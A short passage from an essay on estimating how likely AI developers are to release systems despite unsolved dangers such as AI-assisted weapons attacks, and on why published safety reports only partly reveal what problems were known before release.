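People are already acting on guesses about d. One reader of Dai's post wrote that it had slightly reduced how much they cared about preventing AI-assisted biological and other attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Caring less is a mistake if developers would release their systems whether or not anyone had dealt with that danger. A better estimate of d would require a list of the problems developers knew about before each release, including releases that went ahead without any public incident. Safety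 reports like the one for GPT-6.2 Astra provide part of this list, but they cannot show what the company would have done if one more problem had remained unsolved.
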